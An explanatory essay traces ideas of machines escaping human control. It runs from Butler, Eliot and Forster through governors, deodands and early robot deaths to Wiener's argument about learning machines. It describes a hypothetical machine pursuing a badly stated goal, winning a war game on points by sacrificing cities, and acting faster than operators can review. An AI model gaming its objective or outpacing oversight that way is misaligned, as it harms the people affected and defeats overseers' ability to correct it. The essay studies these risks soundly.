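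Samuel Butler doesn't expect the machines to be cruel. He thinks people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be better off than they are now. In his view, the machines will have good reason to look after people because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors.

In 1863 Butler half accepts the objection that machines can't breed. He says that producing new machines will always remain in human hands, then adds that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, since people would like nothing better. The professor gives a better answer, which is that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He also argues that it doesn't matter that no thimble ever made a thimble, because other machines make thimbles, and a complicated machine is more like a city than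 a single animal.

This is enough to show that machines can evolve. Evolution needs designs to get copied with small changes, and some designs to get copied more often than others, and a factory can do that. But machines that depend on people to copy them don't control their own numbers. Red clover would die out if bees stopped visiting it, and if people stopped building a kind of engine, it would disappear when the last one wore out. Čapek's robots faced the same problem after Helena burned the instructions for making them.

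### War to the death

Butler ends his letter by demanding that people destroy every machine. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, that proves "the mischief is already done" and people are already slaves.

People's dependence on machines does not prove that machines rule them, because people who depend on something may still be getting what they want from it. Most people would starve without farming, for example, but few would say that wheat rules them.

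The Erewhonians also keep some of their machines, destroying only those invented in the previous 271 years. They settle on that number after years of argument over whether to keep a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, which the limit just excludes. Civil wars follow, but the country survives without its newer machines, partly because it lies behind a mountain range and has no industrial neighbour. A country that gives up its machines alone has little defence against those that keep theirs. At the end of the novel, the narrator proposes to return with an armed ship and take the Erewhonians to work on sugar plantations in Queensland.

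### Before and after Butler

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve. Early writers mostly asked whether a machine could copy itself at all. As Taylor and Dorin recount in *Animals and Machines*, a chapter of their later book, the French writer Fontenelle remarked in 1683 that a male and a female dog-machine would produce a third, while two watches could lie side by side all their lives without producing another. In 1802 the clergyman William Paley imagined a watch that did make watches, and argued that the first one would still have needed a designer.

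In 1833 the inventor John Adolphus Etzler planned machines that would make more machines. He based the plan's finances on a tenfold increase every year, which would turn one machine into a million in six years, and he expected this to free everyone from work. The narrator of Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844) finds the sight of machines making machines a cause for "awful" speculation, but doesn't say what he fears. In 1860 the botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by imagining boats that could have offspring. Butler seems to have been the first to combine the idea of machines making machines with evolution and ask who would end up in charge.

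That claim could change, because Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English. Taylor reports in the *Afterword* (2024) to their book that they learned about Etzler only after publishing it.

A few years after Butler's letter, Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described a machine that could learn. Whenever two of its wheels turned together, it would join them with a loose band. The band would tighten each time this happened again, until one wheel turned the other. The machine might also build slightly different copies of itself. Those best at finding fuel would last longest, so natural selection would work without a human breeder, a mechanism missing from Butler's second premise. Marshall thought that a very powerful machine might dig its own coal. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, he presented these ideas to a small discussion club in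 Cambridge, and they remained unpublished until 1994. Later writers, including Turing, knew Butler's version rather than Marshall's.

### Machines as limbs

Butler himself gave the best reply to his argument. His 1865 essay *Lucubratio Ebria* treats machines as additions to the human body and says that "we are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". In *Erewhon*, a second local writer uses this idea against the professor. He says that animals keep all their limbs attached, while many of ours lie about the world until we need them. He considers a leg to be a wooden leg better than any we can make, and a spade to be an extension of the digger's forearm.

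If this is right, machines could not enslave people, because they would be limbs of the people who use them and not a separate race. A better machine would give its user a better limb.

The argument that machines are extra limbs suits a spade, which one person owns and uses, better than a cotton mill, where workers spend all day tending a limb that belongs to someone else. The second writer sees this and doesn't mind. He ranks people by their horsepower and greatly admires the rich, because he thinks only they have a full set of limbs. So on his view people can still end up serving machines in practice, but in doing so they serve the owner.

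The character who defends machines does see one danger in them. They could make people so equal in power that the weak survive as easily as the strong, and the human body could waste away. Taylor and Dorin present this as Butler's own fear because they assume his characters speak for him. That assumption is risky because the two main characters contradict each other.

### Did Butler mean it?

Samuel Butler probably did not mean his argument that machines might come to rule people as a prediction. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he calls the theory that machines will supplant people "obviously absurd". He says he first developed it for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and put it in *Erewhon* to show how easily a clever writer can defend nonsense. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler, a bishop, defended Christianity by comparing it with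 the natural world.

Butler admired Darwin and wanted to reassure him, because some critics had taken *Erewhon* as a joke at Darwin's expense. That gave him a reason to play the theory down to Darwin, but he told the public much the same thing. In the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied laughing at Darwin and hinted that the chapters on machines were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

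The 1863 letter reads like a joke too. Butler looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines" and says that being eaten has made farm animals happier on the whole. But he rewrote the argument twice in nine years, which suggests he may have been serious, though writers also revise jokes. He took the idea of machines as limbs more seriously. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he says that it led to his later theory of life and habit, which he thought "quite sound".

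E. M. Forster, who learned from Butler, described the technique as muddling the actual and the impossible until readers couldn't tell them apart. Butler's argument could be sound even if he was joking, but the technique gives us a reason to look for faults in his comparisons between machines and living things.

### Machines that no longer need people

Butler thought that machines would treat people kindly because they would need them. George Eliot, in *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), imagines machines that would not need people. Her narrator is alarmed by the delicate machines of the day, such as one at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. His optimistic friend Trost replies that machines are only extensions of the human body and need people to build and feed them: "When we cease, they cease."

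The narrator points out that Trost also expects machines to need less and less attention. If that continues, they may eventually supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They would put the least skilled people out of work first and the most skilled last, until people grew feeble and died out. The machines would carry on doing everything that people did, but without consciousness. They would displace people by making them unnecessary, without rebelling or giving orders.

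This answers Trost's claim that machines will always need people, but it doesn't show that people would die out. Most people's survival doesn't depend on a machine needing them. If machines did all the work, there would be plenty to live on. Whether the unemployed got any of it would depend on who owned the machines and what the owners did with the proceeds, which Eliot doesn't discuss.

Butler believed Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Eliot may have been alluding to it. But she knew Darwin and had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, so Taylor and Dorin think she could have reached the same ideas independently.

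### The Machine that stops

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Vashti is content with this, but her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the earth, wants to meet her in person. He finds his way to the surface without permission, and the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, drags him back underground. Later, the authorities abolish the respirators that people need to visit the surface.

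Then the Mending Apparatus begins to fail. The music develops odd noises and the bathwater starts to smell. People complain, but they get used to each fault. Nobody can repair the Machine, because nobody understands more than a small part of it. Eventually the air and light fail too, and everyone underground dies, leaving only some people who live secretly on the surface.

A simple model shows why a broken repair system is so dangerous. Suppose that the Machine develops 100 faults a day and the Apparatus can mend 120. It copes easily. An accident then reduces its capacity to 90, and every ten unmended faults reduce it by one more. There are 10 unmended faults after the first day and 21 after the second, and after *t* days there are

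100 × (1.1<sup>*t*</sup> − 1).

After 25 days the Apparatus can mend nothing. Suppose a team of human engineers can add 20 repairs a day. If they start after seven days, there are about 95 unmended faults, total capacity is just over 100 repairs a day, and the backlog slowly shrinks. If they start a day later, when most people would still have noticed nothing worse than bad music, there are about 114 faults, capacity is below 99, and the Machine still fails, but more slowly.

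Kuno thinks that the Machine has a goal of its own and would let people die if it could run without them. But Forster's ending doesn't depend on this, since the Machine kills people by breaking down. People ruled by a machine would want to be able to stop it, whereas Vashti needs the Machine to keep going, or another way to live when it doesn't. Some precautions against one danger therefore make the other worse. A spare power supply would have saved Vashti, but it would also make a hostile machine harder to switch off.

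The surface-dwellers survive the Machine's breakdown because they can live without it, and for the same reason they could have survived switching it off. In John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), which Taylor and Dorin describe, losing the machine is a happy ending of sorts. A machine looks after a whole people until they can no longer look after themselves, then leaves the planet so that they will have to learn.

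### Which premises need machines with aims?

Butler's first premise, that machines improve faster than organisms, is true and doesn't assume that machines want anything. But it isn't enough to show that machines might come to rule people, because that depends on what they are getting better at. By Butler's own account, watches had been improving for centuries, and they were no closer to ruling anyone.

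His second premise assumes only that people choose which machines to buy, and it partly weakens his argument. If people keep the machines that serve them best, they should end up with obedient machines, just as breeders end up with tame dogs. But a machine that serves its buyer well can be bad for everyone else. If an army buys a better gun and a rival army then does the same, both have chosen sensibly, yet neither is safer. Competition among owners is enough to explain this, even if the guns have no goals of their own.

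Self-regulation could lead to machines with aims, but Butler doesn't show how. A machine that regulates itself normally keeps to a setting that somebody chose. Butler even says that future machines will have the contentment of "a spirit that knows no wants". People might be unable to do without such a machine, but it is hard to see what it would order them to do.

Competition alone is again enough to make people dependent on machines. Suppose that ten cloth-makers in a town all use steam looms, and that each pays £100 a year to keep hand looms and trained weavers in reserve. Once in twenty years, on average, the coal runs out and every steam loom stops. A maker without a reserve then loses £1,000, which averages £50 a year. Anyone who keeps his reserve is therefore £50 a year worse off than rivals who don't, and may not stay in business. If all ten give up their reserves, they save £1,000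 a year between them, but the stoppages cost the whole town an average of £1,500 a year, because each one costs £30,000 once customers who can't get cloth are counted. The town can then no longer do without steam, even though every maker acted sensibly and the looms had no aims of their own. Recent writers on AI call a broader version of this worry gradual disempowerment.

The conclusion is ambiguous, because "serving" can mean looking after something or obeying it. A stoker feeds an engine as a groom feeds a horse, but the horse is Butler's own example of a creature that people rule. Competition can leave people looking after machines they would rather be without. But the machines could rule people, as Butler predicts, only if they wanted something, because otherwise the stoker is taking orders from the engine's owner.

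## Did real machines run out of control and injure the people around them?

Real machines did run out of control and did injure people, but seldom at the same time. The best-studied runaway machines were scientific instruments, and they seem to have hurt nobody. Most of the machines that killed people were moving as their makers intended when somebody was in the way.

In Samuel Butler's day, the most familiar self-regulating machine was the steam engine with a governor, a device that keeps the engine's speed nearly steady. Engineers already knew that a governor could also make the speed swing up and down.

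### From flour mills to steam engines

Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, traces the governor to flour mills. Millstones tend to move apart as they turn faster, which makes worse flour, so eighteenth-century inventors built devices that sensed the speed and pressed the stones together again. Thomas Mead's devices used a centrifugal pendulum, a weight that swings outwards as it whirls round. Matthew Boulton saw such a pendulum in the Albion Mill in London, and by the end of the 1780s he and his partner James Watt were using one on their steam engines. They tried to keep it secret, but somebody copied it in 1793.

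Watt's governor works in a loop:

1. The engine turns a shaft that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms.
2. Part of the load comes off, perhaps because a worker disconnects a loom, and the engine speeds up.
3. The balls swing outwards and the arms open.
4. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve.
5. Less steam reaches the engine, so it slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens a little.

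This doesn't bring the speed all the way back. The valve stays partly closed only while the balls stay further out than before, so the engine has to keep running slightly fast. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), called such a device a moderator and gave its final speed as

*V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*,

where *V* is the normal speed, *P* is the driving power, *R* is the resistance, and *F* is how strongly the device responds to each unit of extra speed. Suppose that *V* is 60 turns a minute and the driving power exceeds the resistance by 20 units. With an *F* of 5 the engine settles at 64 turns a minute, and with an *F* of 20 it settles at 61. An owner who wants a steady speed therefore has a reason to make the response stronger.

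Maxwell used the word "governor" only for a device that keeps increasing the resistance as long as the machine runs too fast. Such a device can settle only at exactly the normal speed, so it removes even a remaining error of one turn a minute. But by the time the speed is right again, the brake may be pressing too hard. The machine then drops below its normal speed, the brake comes off, and the machine speeds up again.

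### Airy's telescope

Astronomers needed steadier motion than most mill owners. As the earth rotates, a star can move about 15 arcseconds across the sky every second (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and a telescope has to turn at the same rate to keep it in view. If the clockwork turning the telescope runs 1 per cent fast, the telescope gets ahead of the star by 9 arcseconds a minute. Around 1840 George Biddell Airy, the Astronomer Royal, used a simple feedback device to keep his telescope on its target, according to the American Society for Cybernetics.

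Airy also analysed the motion of such a regulator mathematically. Bissell says that Airy's 1840 report clearly showed how prone the regulator was to become unstable. The instability came from the regulator's own corrections, and the only harm was that an astronomer lost sight of his star.

### When does a correction die away?

The miller who kept overcorrecting his millstones had a simpler form of the same problem. If each correction is *k* times the current error, an initial error of 1 becomes (1 − *k*)<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* corrections.

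| *k* | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | dies away |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | disappears at once |
| 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | overshoots, but dies away |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | never settles |
| 2.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4 | grows |

Every correction in the table is in the right direction, but those in the last row are too large. Delay makes the problem worse, as it did for the miller. If the regulator acts on a measurement that is one step old, the next error is the present error minus *k* times the previous one. With a *k* of 1.5 and two initial errors of 1, the next errors are −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.6.

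A real governor acts continuously, and its own moving parts take time to speed up and slow down, so a single multiplier can't describe its behavior. Maxwell wrote that a disturbance can grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing more and more widely, or swing less and less widely. In a good governor, every disturbance shrinks. To find out which will happen, he reduced the equations of motion to a single equation whose roots show how fast each part of the disturbance grows or shrinks. The disturbance dies away if every real root is negative and every complex root has a negative real part.

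In modern notation, his result for the cubic equation

*x*<sup>3</sup> + *px*<sup>2</sup> + *qx* + *r* = 0

is that the disturbance dies away when *p*, *q* and *r* are all positive and *pq* is greater than *r*. The borderline case shows where this comes from. If the swings neither grow nor shrink, the cubic must factor into (*x* + *p*)(*x*<sup>2</sup> + *q*). Multiplying this out gives *x*<sup>3</sup> + *px*<sup>2</sup> + *qx* + *pq*, so *r* is exactly *pq*. When *r* is smaller than that the swings die away, and when it is larger they grow.

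Maxwell applied this to a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built. It kept a coil spinning steadily in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, as Cambridge Digital Library's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* explains. The governor has a movable piece that works a brake, and it is stable when

*Y*(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*) > *G*.

Here *M* and *B* are the inertia of the machine and of the movable piece, and *F* is again the strength of the response to speed. *G* is the extra braking for each unit that the piece moves, and *Y* is the drag on the piece. If *M*, *B*, *F* and *Y* are all 1, the machine is stable only if *G* is less than 2, so a brake with a *G* of 3 makes it unstable. Doubling the drag raises the limit to 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, which makes the same brake safe. In Jenkin's governor, the drag came from a weight attached to the movable piece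 and hung in a thick liquid.

The governor also had adjustments that altered its power. When these made the regulation rapid enough, the governor began what Maxwell called "a dancing motion", and the main shaft jerked. He wrote that inventors of such machines "naturally confine their attention to the way in which it is designed to act". An inventor who checks only that his governor slows a fast machine and speeds up a slow one will miss this fault, because a dancing governor does both.

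A dancing governor is in one respect less alarming than the table suggests, because its swings grow only until the governor reaches the limits of its movement. The operator has also not fully lost control if he can still shut off the power. The danger depends on what the governor is attached to, and a jerking shaft is far more dangerous in a mill than in a laboratory.

Maxwell could not solve the problem for more complicated machines. Combining two governors gave him a fifth-degree equation, for which he found two necessary conditions but could not show that they were enough. He wrote that this combined governor "has been constructed and used", so people were relying on it before anyone could prove it stable. Edward Routh found a general test, which won him a Cambridge prize in 1877, and Adolf Hurwitz in Zurich later independently found an equivalent one. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation says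 Maxwell's paper was largely overlooked until 1948, when Norbert Wiener named the field of cybernetics.

### A fine on the engine

English law had long allowed a coroner's jury to declare an object that had killed someone a deodand. The owner then had to forfeit the object or pay its value to the Crown. Crimes of the Centuries' *Deodands* (2020) gives the example of John Nelson of Maryport, whose fowling gun exploded in his face in December 1843. The inquest put a deodand of ten shillings on the gun.

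Nelson's gun and most burst boilers were cases of breakage rather than loss of control. A boiler with a stuck safety valve would come closer to loss of control, because the pressure would keep rising while the fire burned, and the stoker might not be able to put the fire out in time.

Railways made deodands much more expensive. According to Crimes of the Centuries, inquest juries began to use them to punish negligence, with examples of £2,000 on a railway engine, 4,000 times the sum on Nelson's gun. In 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading, killing third-class passengers. The jury put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. It believed that "great blame attached to the company", according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. The passenger trucks had been immediately behind the tender. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the railway's engineer,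 told the inquest that this was the safest place for them because other trains had often run into the back of luggage trains. The company appealed and got the sum substantially reduced, according to the Friends of the National Railway Museum.

A train with a driver can still be impossible to stop in time, though it isn't strictly an artificial agent because somebody guides it. Suppose a train is travelling at 18 metres a second and its brakes slow it by 0.3 metres a second every second. It needs 540 metres to stop. If the driver sees a landslip 200 metres ahead, he will hit it at about 14 metres a second, even if the brakes work perfectly and he applies them immediately.

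In the 1840s, the Sonning jury imposed a deodand on the engine because the law let them do so, but they blamed the company. Although a deodand can look like a punishment for a guilty machine, the jury did not believe that the engine had meant to kill. Similarly, the jury at Nelson's inquest did not have to find the gun guilty of anything to put a price on it.

In March 1845 Lord Campbell introduced a bill to deal with deodands, a system he considered "full of absurdities". Hansard's *House Of Commons* records that on 11 August 1846 the Commons passed two bills, one to abolish deodands and one on compensation for deaths by accident. From 1 September, the first, reproduced in Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)*, ended the forfeiture of any object that had "moved to or caused the death of man". The second let a dead person's relatives claim damages. Families could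 now get money that would have gone to the Crown, but only if they showed that a person or company was at fault.

### The robot that shot its inventor

In 1932 newspapers reported that a robot called Alpha had shot Harry May, the Englishman who built it. Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot Shoots His Inventor (1932)* retells the press account. May put a pistol in the robot's hand in front of an audience in Brighton and walked across the room to set up a target. The two-ton robot then stood up without being told to. May ordered it to sit, but it stepped forward and slowly raised the pistol while women screamed.

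The claims that Alpha weighed two tons and could walk are hard to believe. When Alpha appeared at Macy's department store in New York in 1934, Time's *Science* described it as 6 feet 4 inches tall and sitting on a dais with its feet bolted to the floor. A man of that height might have a volume of 0.1 cubic metres, and that much solid steel would weigh about 780 kg. Even if Alpha were solid steel, it would have had to be more than twice as bulky as the man to weigh two tons. May could have altered his robot between 1932 and 1934, but it would be odd to bolt down the feet of a machine that could walk.

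Alpha probably didn't act by itself. It had appeared at the London Radio Exhibition in 1932 as a publicity stunt for Mullard, a maker of radio valves, according to Gizmodo's *Alpha the Robot (1932)*. May claimed that it used a cathode-ray oscillograph to recognise changes in the pitch of a voice. The web page *Alpha* (2013) dismisses this as showmanship and says that an assistant hidden offstage almost certainly worked the robot.

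It is unclear whether the pistol hurt May at all. In the Salt Lake Tribune's version, from October 1932, the robot Alpha fires too soon and hits him. Gizmodo's *The “true story” of a robot who shot his creator in 1932* describes that article as a mixture of fiction and reality. The most believable part is the pistol going off early, since that would take only a faulty trigger or a clumsy assistant. In either case, the robot would not have been acting on goals of its own.

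Retellings of the shooting gave Alpha a motive. Gizmodo's *Coming to America* calls the American stories wildly exaggerated, and says some quoted May as saying he had known Alpha would turn against him one day. On 27 September 1932, a Louisiana newspaper, the Ruston Daily Leader, was already drawing a moral from the shooting. By then, audiences had known Čapek's murderous robots for over a decade and *Frankenstein* for more than a century.

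Gizmodo Australia suggests that people believed the story because robots stood for runaway automation and lost jobs. It cites a book by Virginia Postrel, who wrote that about a quarter of jobless Americans blamed automation for their unemployment by the end of the Depression. This may explain why the story spread, although a worker could fear for his job without believing that a robot would shoot him. In 1934 Alpha was still performing with a gun, and a film shows it firing blanks, so May evidently didn't think the story was bad for business.

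### Robert Williams and Kenji Urada

The first recorded deaths from industrial robots came decades later, and these robots did work without a person guiding each movement. On 25 January 1979, a robot killed Robert Williams, aged 25, at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The robot was part of a system that fetched parts from storage. According to Guinness World Records' *First human killed by a robot*, the robot had begun to run slowly, so Williams reportedly climbed into the storage rack to get parts by hand. The robot's arm hit him in the head and killed him instantly.

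This is mainly a case of literal obedience. The robot's task was to move parts, and its makers had apparently given it no way to avoid a person in the rack. His family's lawsuit claimed that it had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was coming, like the silent bell-striker in Melville's story. If so, it also had an unreachable stop, because a worker cannot stop an arm he doesn't know is moving towards him. Dependence may also have played a small part, since Williams went into the rack to keep parts moving when the machine fell behind.

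A jury took two and a half hours to decide against the robot's manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, and ordered it to pay the family $10 million, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. Under the old law of deodands, the Crown would have received the robot's value.

Kenji Urada, aged 37, died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. *Homicidial robot* (2020), a blog post that seems to reproduce a press report, says he entered a prohibited area around a robot to repair it, and its arm pinned him against a gear-cutting machine. The Labour Standards Bureau of Hyogo prefecture disclosed the details, and the report calls it the first such accident in Japan.

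Urada's death is better evidence of an unreachable stop switch than Williams's, because a man pinned by a robot's arm is unlikely to be able to reach one. It also involves literal obedience, since the arm moved as it would have with no one in its path. The prohibited area protected people only while they stayed outside it. A repairman has to go in, so the important precaution for him was to make sure the robot could not move while he was there.

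Nothing in the report suggests that the robot that killed Urada had goals of its own, although the blog's title makes his death sound like murder. The same is true of the robot at Flat Rock, the engine at Sonning and Jenkin's governor. This isn't surprising, because none of these machines could have planned to hurt anyone. These cases are good evidence about machines that repeat a set movement or hold a set speed, but they can't establish how a machine able to make plans would behave.

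Safety equipment sometimes contributed to an accident. The CDC, the American public health agency, describes the death of a man operating a die-casting system in Michigan in 1984. Colleagues found him pinned between the back of a robot and a four-inch-thick steel safety pole meant to restrict unwanted movements of the robot's arm. The robot had stalled but was still pressing on his chest, and his heart stopped. He died five days later. Without the pole, the robot might have knocked him aside instead of pinning him.

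## Why did Norbert Wiener think a learning machine could defeat its operator's purpose?

Wiener thought that a learning machine could find ways of reaching its goal that nobody had foreseen, and act on them before anyone could judge them. If the goal was not quite what the operator wanted, the operator would find out too late. The factory robots that killed Robert Williams and Kenji Urada only repeated set movements, but a computer program had learned to beat its author at checkers twenty years before Williams died.

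Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener was working on a new antiaircraft cannon during the Second World War when he and several colleagues developed the science of feedback systems that he named cybernetics. He presented his argument about learning machines in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published it in May 1960.

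### The argument

Wiener disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People who held this belief often concluded that humans could always interfere with a machine, and so they dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control. Wiener thought this dismissal might have been reasonable in Butler's time, when machines had only power. By 1960 they also had some capacity for thinking and communication. His own argument has four steps.

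1. A learning machine finds strategies that its programmer did not foresee.
2. It acts faster than people can work out what it is doing.
3. Their corrections therefore come late.
4. So if the operator has stated its purpose badly, the machine carries out the bad version before he can amend it.

Wiener accepts that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But if a machine finishes its task in an hour and its operator needs a week to understand what it did, the operator will understand it too late to prevent any harm.

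### How a program learned checkers

Wiener's main example for the first step was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM. Unlike tic-tac-toe, checkers is too complicated for a player to follow every line of play to the end. As Wiener explains in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), such a program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. The score is a weighted combination of several signs of good play, such as having more pieces, being able to move them freely and commanding many squares.

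Wiener gives two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and pieces, 10:3:2 and 9:4:4. Suppose the program can choose between two captures with the following made-up values.

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces gained | Score with 10:3:2 | Score with 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture one piece | 6 | 4 | 1 | 74 | 74 |
| Capture three pieces | 5 | 5 | 3 | 71 | 77 |

The program captures one piece with the first set of weights and three with the second. A program that never changed its weights would make the same choice every time, so an opponent could keep using any trick that worked against it. A learning program also examines the games it has already played. It adjusts the weights to give higher scores to positions that occur mainly in games it won and lower scores to those that occur mainly in games it lost, then plays on with the new weights.

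After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reports, such programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. They were still clumsy at finishing games, because they used the same strategy when the board was nearly empty as when it was full. Samuel, who was no expert, usually lost to his program for a considerable period, but could beat it again after a little more instruction and practice.

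Wiener argues that Samuel could not have foreseen all the program's new habits, because if he had, he should have had no difficulty in beating it. This does not quite follow, because a checkers program could win by being faster and more careful than a person, just as a calculator is better at multiplication than a designer who knows exactly how it works. Better evidence that Samuel did not foresee the habits is that the program's weights changed during play and he did not choose the new ones.

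Wiener also says that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel lost some of his ability to predict what his program would do, but he did not lose control of it, because he wanted it to win, it won, and he could stop it whenever he liked. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already pointed out that a programmer annoyed at losing to his own chess machine could easily weaken its play. Samuel's program therefore supports only the first step of Wiener's argument. Wiener needed other examples to show that an unforeseen strategy could do harm.

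### Can a machine know more than its designer?

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had already asked the more basic question of how a machine could do better than its maker in a 1952 paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" The editor's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) summarises the paper. The argument from design, a traditional argument for the existence of God, takes it as obvious that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put into it. Ashby replied that it can if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience, because the extra design then comes from the machine's surroundings.

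This explains how Samuel could lose to his own checkers program. The program learned from the games it played, so an opponent could teach it things about checkers that Samuel didn't know. Its skill still depended on what was put into it, but not all of that had to come from Samuel.

In the 1956 paper, Ashby answers the objection that a device can select only what its designer has made it select. He says medieval engineers must often have thought that no machine could amplify a man's power, since it could not give out more work than he put in. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal. He lifts the coal with his own strength, and the coal supplies the rest of the energy.

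Ashby thought that people could amplify selection in the same way, and he measured selection in bits. Suppose a man needs a plumber, knows only Brown and Green, and decides on Green. Choosing one of two is a one-bit selection. That choice leads directly to a much larger one when his secretary picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits because 2<sup>15.6</sup> is roughly 50,000.

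Ashby's homeostat worked on this principle. It rested when its four needles stayed steady in the centre. If somebody upset its settings, it tried new ones from a random collection of about 300,000 combinations until the needles were steady again. Ashby chose the resting condition, but he didn't know which combination would satisfy it.

Searching like this could take absurdly long for a harder problem. A thousand settings, each with a hundred possible values, have 100<sup>1,000</sup> combinations. But if the machine can find the right value for each setting separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which would take just over a day at one a second. Ashby thought many social and economic problems might at least partly break up this way, though he admitted nobody had explored the question properly.

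Ashby hoped to use such machines on society itself. As an example, he suggested looking for an organisation that would keep unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below 10 a week and every family's income above £500 a year. The machine would reject one arrangement after another until it found one that met these conditions and lasted. But a country that drafted everyone into a closely guarded army and paid each family £501 a year would also meet the conditions and last. Ashby showed how a machine could find solutions that its designer would never have thought of, which meant that it could also find some the designer would never have wanted.

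### Six hundred actions in ten minutes

Suppose a machine acts once a second, and its operator spends ten minutes reviewing one action. In that time the machine takes 600 more. If he decides the action was a mistake, he then has to deal with the 600 later ones, some of which may depend on it.

If every action needs a ten-minute review, the operator can check 48 in an eight-hour day, while the machine takes 28,800. Checking one day's work would take him 600 working days. He could make the machine wait for his approval each time, but it would then act only 48 times a day, and he presumably bought it for its speed. He could instead check one action in every 600, chosen at random. This would reveal a common mistake fairly quickly, but if only ten of the day's actions were harmful, he would have about a 1 in 60 chance of seeing any of them.

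The delay matters much less if the operator can undo what the machine has done. A bad move in checkers loses a game at most, and a clerk can usually reverse a wrong payment the next day. Wiener worried mainly about actions that are both fast and irrevocable.

He also thought that operators often lacked information rather than power. An operator may have a switch that works and not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but the patient can't stand because he can't feel what position his body is in.

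Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and he can sell 8,000, he will have 360,000 too many after 180 days. The factory runs slowly enough for a person to follow, and the owner could have stopped it on any morning, but he heard about his sales too late. A slow machine can therefore cause the same trouble as a fast one if its operator learns the results late enough.

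Wiener says problems arise whenever two connected systems work at very different speeds, whichever is faster. He applies this to scientists, who work inside a process so slow that fifty years of it are like one day in a person's life. A scientist may believe that his research serves human ends, but he will see only a small part of what it leads to.

### A victory on points

The last step of Wiener's argument depends on the operator having stated the purpose badly. His main example is nuclear war, for which he thought people would quite likely use learning machines. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart".

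Suppose that a war game awards one point for each enemy missile base destroyed. One plan destroys 80 bases and loses none of the country's own cities, while another destroys 90 and loses 30 cities. The machine picks the second plan, which scores 90 points to the first plan's 80. If the programmer then deducts a quarter of a point for each lost city, the second plan still wins, by 82.5 to 80. He has to deduct more than a third of a point per city for the first plan to win. So he must remember to include the cities in the scoring and also set how much they are worth.

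The same fault appears in the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, both of which Wiener cites, but learning makes it worse. Unlike the apprentice's broom, which never gets better at carrying water, a learning machine might at first find only the plan that spares the cities and then, with more practice, find one that doesn't, even though its goal hasn't changed.

Wiener concluded that anyone who uses a machine he can't interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He had little evidence that anybody meant to let a machine start a war. In 1964 he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was toying with the idea. He thought the problem was urgent because of that assumption, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

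### What the books add

The earlier of Wiener's two books for general readers, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), deals more with people's jobs than with badly stated goals. Wiener hoped that machines would free people from drudgery, but he saw that they could also displace and dehumanise them. He expected an "abrupt and final" end to the demand for purely repetitive factory labor. In this case the machine does exactly what the factory owner wants but harms other people. By August 1963, when he wrote the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he considered unemployment from automation a serious problem that had already arrived.

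In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener observes that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong. If a machine makes these comparisons itself and nobody can inspect it until it has finished, a catastrophe is much more likely. He says he would hate to ride in the first automobile that steered itself by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over when it was heading for a tree.

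The handle works because the passenger can see the tree. Wiener made a similar point about failsafe devices, which make a breakdown harmless. For example, engineers can design a pump to empty itself when it fails instead of exploding. He thought such devices were useful, but only against dangers people have already recognised. An engineer who has never considered that a machine might win a war by sacrificing the country cannot fit a device to prevent it.

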